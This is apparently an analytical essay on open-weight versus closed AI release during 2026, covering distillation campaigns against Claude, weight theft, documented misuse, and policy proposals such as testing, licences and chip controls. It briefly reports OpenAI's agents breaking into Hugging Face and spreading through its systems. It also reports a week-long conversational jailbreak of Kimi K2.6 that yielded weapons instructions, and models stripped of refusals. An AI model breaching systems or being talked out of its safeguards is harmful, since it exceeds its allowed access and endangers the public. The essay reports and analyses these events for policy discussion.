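If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of Alibaba's alleged exchanges took place after 5 June, when Anthropic already knew about the campaign. Anthropic may instead have traced some earlier traffic to Alibaba only later. Either way, knowing about the copying didn't enable Anthropic to end it quickly. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a developer can often identify such accounts only after much of the copying has happened, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). Since distillation can work with few examples, a developer could block 99 per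 cent of a campaign this large and still have a great deal copied.

Stronger safeguards seem to make a model's abilities harder to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not publicly available. If this account is right, some of the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, came from closed models. Anthropic did not say how much, and most of it may have come from Zhipu's own training.

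Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its logs. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since jointly accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was at the core of the developers' strategy.

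The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply when the Associated Press (2026) asked them about the agencies' report. Alibaba also had not answered questions about Anthropic's June letter when the state-run Global Times covered the dispute. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later named SenseTime as a buyer of exchanges with Claude.

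China's Ministry of Commerce responded to an American accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to the summary in CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Developers everywhere do use distillation, often on their own models, but that doesn't rebut the claim that these companies used fake accounts to copy someone else's.

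Anthropic says that the classifiers and other safeguards around Claude don't transfer to a model trained on Claude's answers. In its own experiments, a model distilled this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on had little to do with those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. So a developer can't keep a dangerous ability from being copied simply by blocking questions about it.

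### Stolen and leaked weights

Stealing Fable's weights would give a thief much more than a distilled approximation. The thief would have Mythos, because the classifiers, the 30-day record of traffic and the power to ban users would stay with Anthropic. Running the model would take a lot of computing power, but a government or a large criminal group could buy enough.

The known leaks, of Meta's first LLaMA model and Stable Diffusion, came to light because somebody posted the files. A developer might never notice a thief who kept the files secret. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, and theft of weights isn't one of them, so the lack of a case there doesn't show that nobody has tried to steal them.

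The break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of how model weights might be stolen. OpenAI's agents collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend before the company stopped them. Hugging Face publishes most of the models on its servers anyway, but at a company that keeps its weights secret, a similar intrusion could permanently end closed release for its best model.

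### What is known about open models in use

The record for open models begins with downloads, but the millions of monthly downloads of gpt-oss, for example, don't mean it has millions of users. A company's software may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while a hosting company might download it once and offer it to a million people.

Modified versions are easier to find, because many people publish them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models modified to remove their refusals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that gpt-oss alone had hundreds of such versions within months of its release. These counts include models that differ only in size or file format, and omit any that people keep private or publish under another name. They also don't measure harm, since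 many users may only want to avoid unnecessary refusals.

Sexual images of children are the clearest case of documented harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them. They also cite research that identified language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. There is much less evidence of how often people use open models to cause harm through text or hacking.

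Anthropic, a closed provider, found that a Chinese military researcher was using Claude to write software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default targets to 12 sites in Taiwan. The researcher also ran another model on a private network and connected the software to it. Anthropic knows about that model only because the researcher used Claude for the same project. After banning the account, Anthropic could no longer see the work, which may have continued.

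Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, which develop open-weight models, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Kimi to analyse surveillance video of a single person. Engineers working for a Chinese police force thought they were using DeepSeek to compare people's movements with police records. These requests aren't a random sample, and neither company has confirmed the account. If it is accurate, people use open-weight developers' services for some of the same troubling work as closed developers' services, and the public learned of these requests only because they reached a closed developer's servers.

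Tests by outsiders add a little more evidence. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to ignore its safeguards, after which the model produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard did this through conversation alone, without changing the weights, so the same kind of attack might work on a closed model. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard's warning when CBS News published the story.

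### Research, defence and competition

Outside researchers can do far more with an open model than with a closed one. They can study its internals, retrain it, and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Most of the work on removing refusals and filtering training data needed weights that researchers could change.

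Closed developers decide who may test their models, what the testers may do and sometimes what they may publish. The UK AI Security Institute had only a short time to test Fable before Anthropic described the results. But the tests that matter most for public safety may involve models too dangerous to publish, and outsiders can study those only if the developer gives them access.

Open models also bring AI to people who would otherwise go without it, and Petropoulos and colleagues mention start-ups, teachers and governments. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix flaws. Hugging Face's experience that month supports this argument. The signatories included Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

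Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and increase competition, but did not agree that they generally help defenders more than attackers. He pointed out that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences against it would take years to develop. The companies may be right about software and Amodei about viruses.

There is less evidence on competition. Open models are usually cheaper, and many companies build on them, but none of the records here measure how much less customers pay as a result or how many new businesses exist because of open weights. The large number of downloads means the benefit is probably substantial, but download counts don't measure its size.

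| Point of comparison | Closed release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing misuse | Developers can search their logs, but miss traffic they don't monitor | Hosting companies may see requests; nobody sees private use |
| Stopping misuse | Developers can ban users, some of whom return within days | Platforms can remove files, but copies remain |
| Correcting faults | One change reaches every user | Users decide whether to install a new version |
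| Preventing copies | Weights stay private unless stolen; distillation copies some abilities | No protection |
| Serving legitimate users | Refusals and withdrawals affect honest users too; trusted access helps some | Full use for anyone with suitable hardware |
| Outside research | Depends on the developer's permission | Anyone can study and change the model |

### Why the incidents can't be counted against each other

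Closed models appear in far more published incidents than open ones, apart from abuse imagery. It would be a mistake to conclude that they cause more harm. An incident gets into the record only if someone notices it, works out which model was involved and decides to publish. In symbols,

R = N × d × p

where R is the number of published incidents, N is the number that happened, d is the share that someone detects and traces to a model, and p is the share of those that someone makes public.

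A closed provider can make d fairly large because it keeps logs. For an open model on a private machine, d may be close to zero. If the public record contains two incidents of fraud with open models, there might have been 20 such frauds, of which one in ten became known, or 1,000, of which one in 500 did. Nobody knows how many people use open models privately either, so nobody can calculate how often they misuse them.

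The Hugging Face incident shows that identifying the model behind an attack can depend on the provider. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it didn't know whether the intruders had used an open model or a closed one without its safeguards. The public learned which models were involved because OpenAI recognised its own models' activity. If someone had carried out the same attack with a private copy of an open model, the victim would have had the same log of 17,000 events but possibly no way to identify the model.

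Abuse imagery is an exception because investigators can find the images without access to anyone's logs, and the files or the places where people share them may show how they were made. The record is probably more balanced between open and closed models for harms like this, which leave public evidence, than for help with planning a crime or understanding a virus. That may be part of the reason open models stand out in cases of abuse imagery.

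The closed record also has gaps. Providers choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to show both that threats are serious and that their safeguards work. Anthropic reported that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos. Effective safeguards on these models may explain this, but Fable had been available for less than three months by the end of the period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it found.

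Many cases can't be clearly classed as open or closed release. The dating-app company used models from several developers for different jobs, and the scientists' platform sent each question to whichever model would answer it. If users combine models like this, counting each incident against a single developer is misleading.

Some of the missing records probably exist, because companies that publish open weights often also sell access to the same models, and their servers process the requests as Anthropic's do. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and Xiaomi saved some of their customers' conversations to train future models. The two companies could search those conversations for misuse and publish what they find, but this would leave out everyone who runs a model on their own computers.

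## Policy proposals and whether they work after weights are copied

Governments and companies argued about open weights throughout the second half of 2026, although nobody could say how often people misuse open models in private. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, set off the argument. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day the model had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for web programming. Shares in AI companies fell. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026).

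### The dispute of July 2026

Some American officials wanted to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, traces the idea to rules the Commerce Department drafted in summer 2025. Advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked those drafts, but K3 and White House staff changes gave supporters of restriction new influence. Their options included sanctions on Chinese developers, security warnings, and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them.

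Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter went from 25 signatories to 50 within a day, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

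Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In a post published by Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, whether their weights were open or closed. He also feared misuse, but thought that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

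The two sides agreed on more than the publicity suggested. Both opposed a general ban and wanted the law to deal with unlawful copying from closed models. They disagreed about whether openness usually helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei went further than the letter in wanting compulsory tests before release.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, disagrees with Amodei about where the danger lies. He believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while staff are testing a new model, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He argues that open models come out after testing and after similar models have been available as a service for some time. He adds that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions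 could leak it. He wants an international safety organisation to judge models, because he doesn't think a single company should decide whether its own model is safe.

Sanfilippo is right that closed release doesn't protect against a developer's own mistakes, but his account of open releases is too generous. Casper and colleagues found that hardly any developers had reported testing their open models against tampering. The public also hadn't been able to use Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 made similar hacking skills available to everyone. And if a leak is dangerous because it lets anyone use a model, publishing the same model would be dangerous too. His argument is a good reason to secure and inspect laboratories, but a weaker reason to publish their strongest models.

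### From August to December

On 4 August the White House told American developers that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Officials turned to purchasing rules and disclosure instead. ZeroHedge's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services built on them. The department signed the order on 24 July, the date of the industry letter, but it became public only on 19 October. The order does not apply to private companies. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)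 reports that in November the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites whether they used Chinese models.

By then American companies relied on these models a good deal. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report published that month. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, 60 per cent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Those figures exclude copies on private machines.

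Meanwhile, China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report that Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines. President Xi Jinping, however, had called for encouraging open source the day after Moonshot announced K3. On 16 October the ministry proposed requiring an export licence for the weights and other core technology of the largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some public measure. Only four Chinese models, including K3, had passed the parameter threshold, and none was thought to have passed the compute threshold.

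The draft would exempt technology that is already public, including published weights, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Open-source exports might also qualify for automatic authorisation. If officials grant this freely, the licence will be little more than a formality. Exporters have had to register covered technology since 16 October, but it isn't settled which activities count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the rules as a proposal.

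The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson cited the risk of criminals or other hostile groups attacking critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

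### Eight proposals compared

The proposals differ in how they separate benign models from dangerous ones and in who they apply to. Most do little about copies that already exist, and several depend on other countries cooperating.

| Proposal | Line it relies on | Whom it binds | Copies already made | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Capability | Developers before release | No effect | Needs their governments' agreement |
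| Tiered openness | Capability, then access | Developers before release | No effect | Needs their governments' agreement |
| Delayed release | Distance behind the best models | Developers before release | No effect | One early release can defeat it |
| Bans on use or purchase | Country of origin | Law-abiding users | Lawful users must stop using them | They lose customers but can still publish |
| Controls on chips, cloud and hosting | Computing power | Chip sellers and hosting companies | Harder to run if the model is large | Slows their training |
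| Licences for weights | Capability or compute | Anyone who wants to publish or export | No effect | Only their own government can require one |
| Safe harbour for scheduled releases | Timing | Developers who accept the bargain | No effect, and adds new ones | Only those who want the protection |
| Liability that follows control | Conduct | Whoever runs or changes the model | Covers people a court can find | Only those within a court's reach |

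### Testing before release

Amodei's tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testing before release leaves the developer time to act on a bad result. Amodei wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, rather than assume that they are.

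His post doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails. A closed developer could tighten the model's safeguards and still offer it. An open-weight developer would probably have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private, so the same test would restrict open developers more. Testing would then work as a licence to publish, which is roughly what the letter's signatories fear. If failure had no consequences, the tests would give defenders some warning but wouldn't keep the model from attackers.

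A government can test foreign weights once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but to test them earlier it needs help from the developer or the developer's government. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because China would benefit too. The October draft slightly supports his view, since it would also prohibit the export of certain methods for genetically enhancing pathogens, as Akin notes. But a government can more easily keep a technology at home than let outsiders inspect it.

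### Tiers and delays

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed tiered openness, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer releases a model. DeepSeek's risk policy is one company's version of this idea. Most models could stay fully open under such a system. The developer of a borderline model could choose something between full release and none, such as starting with a hosted service or giving the weights to vetted researchers.

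A developer can't undo a release, so the assessment has to be most reliable for the models that are about to be published. But tests are weakest at showing that a model is safe.

Delayed release needs less judgement. A developer would publish weights only when the model was some agreed distance behind the best closed ones, which would give defenders time to use the closed models first. The weakness is competition. Suppose several developers could publish equally capable models, and developer i would do so tᵢ months after the first closed model. The public then gets the capability after

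T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

months. Imagine five developers who would publish after 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 months. T is 4. If a government makes the fastest one wait a year, T rises only to 6, because the second developer publishes then. Those two months might be useful for fixing software, but the government would have to bind all the early publishers to gain much more. The same is true of any rule that stops only some developers from publishing.

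This gives China unusual influence. Transpacifica points out that Chinese developers supply nearly all of the newest open language models, so a delay imposed by Beijing would raise T far more than one imposed by Washington. The October draft could delay releases without being called a delay. Its top-ten condition applies at the time of export, so a model below the other two thresholds would no longer need a licence once enough better models had appeared. But the other two thresholds are fixed, and Alibaba was planning models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could also keep a model's parameter count just below the threshold, or rush a release out before the rule takes effect.

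### Bans on use and purchase

A ban on Chinese models separates models by origin, which indicates little about what they can do. Such a ban makes most sense for a government's own computers. The Department of Homeland Security argued that official use of DeepSeek could send sensitive data to China. A government can also find out what its agencies run, though not always quickly. In September, for example, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

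If an agency or company runs the weights on its own servers, its data need not go to China. The remaining fear is hidden flaws in the model. According to Uren, the congressional report warned that ordinary security tests might miss these, but he replied that this could be true of any AI system. The delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it treated such models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which seems a sensible precaution with American models too.

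A ban on private companies' use of open models would be hard to apply to copies. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would treat a Chinese model on an American company's own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, has already built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Officials would have to trace the ancestry of every model to enforce a ban that covered such derivatives, but if the ban exempted them, a company could avoid it with a little fine-tuning.

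The ban would also be expensive for the people who obeyed it. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a hosted service. A letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 others cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products. Compulsory disclosure would cost less, but it would only embarrass companies and wouldn't affect attackers. The congressional report also recommended that the United States develop more open models. This could reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't reduce misuse, since an attacker can download an American model just as easily.

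### Chips, cloud and hosting

Controlling hardware is attractive mainly because chips can't be copied the way files can. Amodei argues that China can't train more powerful models than the United States without American chips. His claim fits published estimates. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the October draft.

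K3 nevertheless came close to the best American models. White House officials accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and distilling Fable. Moonshot either evaded the chip controls, as the officials claim, or needed fewer chips than the controls assumed. Either way, the controls achieved less than their supporters hoped, though K3 might have arrived even sooner without them. China is also developing its own chip supply, and DeepSeek said in September that it aimed to deploy more than 160,000 Huawei chips, according to ZeroHedge. Sanfilippo expects Chinese progress to continue whatever the export policy. Chip controls are probably better seen as a way to lengthen the lag between closed and open models than as a way to fix a line between benign and dangerous ones.

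Hardware also gives governments some influence over copies that people have already downloaded. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user who wanted to keep all the weights in the chips' memory would need

1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1

or at least 12 chips, before allowing any space for the work itself. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens need different ones, so the rest must be available too. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, and a government could require that company to check its customers and look for misuse.

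This is one of the few measures that would still work after publication. It would work less well as people compressed large models or distilled them into small ones, and it would not affect any state or company with its own data centre. Hosting companies can also be in another country. The Decoder reports that Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if Washington frightened the large cloud companies away from Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". Akin notes that under China's draft, deploying a restricted model on foreign servers would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API would not.

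### Licences to publish

A licence requirement lets a government stop a dangerous release before any copies exist. It works even better on a hosted model, because the government can also withdraw permission later. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos through an unpublished letter requiring export licences, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned within three weeks with extra safeguards, but the episode gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government can't cut off.

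A licence for publishing weights would face a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts applying the First Amendment are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled against export licences for encryption software because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

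Free-speech protection doesn't rule out all regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, since a person who reads them learns very little. A government could use this difference to defend a licensing requirement, although researchers use weights to study how models work. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. A narrow rule based on a model's demonstrated ability to help with mass killing would probably be easier to defend than one covering every model above a compute threshold.

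China's government has no comparable obstacle, but its draft would not restrict weights that are already public and could not require American or French developers to get a licence. To stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rules by moving abroad, the draft would also require transfers of control to a foreign owner to be registered.

### Legal protection and liability

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, has proposed offering developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from certain legal claims, in exchange for releasing models openly on a schedule. This could produce a steady supply of American open models without forcing anyone to publish, and a period of closed access before each release would give defenders time to prepare.

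A developer that agrees to a schedule commits before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, so the bargain would need an exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. Someone would have to define danger and test for it. Protecting developers from minor claims might be harmless, but protecting them from liability for catastrophic misuse would reward them for publishing while removing one of their reasons to be careful.

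Applied to liability, the principle in Buytaert's essay *Responsibility follows control* would make a developer liable for the service it runs and a company that downloads and retrains a model liable for its own version. This suits ordinary commercial harm. For example, a hospital that adapts a model knows its patients and can test the result, whereas the original developer may not know that the hospital exists. The Atlantic Council likewise wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code".

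The principle works badly for the worst cases. An attacker who runs a model at home controls it completely but may be impossible to find or unable to pay for the damage. The developer could escape responsibility by publishing the weights, because doing so gives up control. SB 1047 would have closed this gap by making developers answer for cheap modifications to their models. A more limited solution is to treat publication as a decision the developer controls, and to hold the developer liable if it ignored clear evidence of danger. Buytaert accepts something similar when he allows governments to block a release in rare cases. Under either approach, a court would have little power over a foreign developer with no business or property in the court's country.

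### What the parties' positions can show

Almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google sell access to the models through their cloud services. Many of the smaller signatories want cheaper alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic would face less competition if Chinese models were harder to use, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused it of using safety to defend its business. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Such lobbying doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, who denied wanting a ban on open weights but openly asked for other measures that would hold Chinese developers back.

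These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but a statement is more informative when the people making it have nothing to gain from it. The letter's signatories made one such statement when they admitted that released weights are beyond control and that changed copies are hard to trace. Amodei made another when he admitted that a ban on business use would shield American AI companies without stopping attackers. Both points are also easy to check against the evidence.

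The predictions in the letter and Amodei's post about whether openness helps defenders or attackers deserve less trust, because neither measures how much easier an attack becomes when a particular model's weights are public. The number of companies that signed the letter is not evidence about this either.
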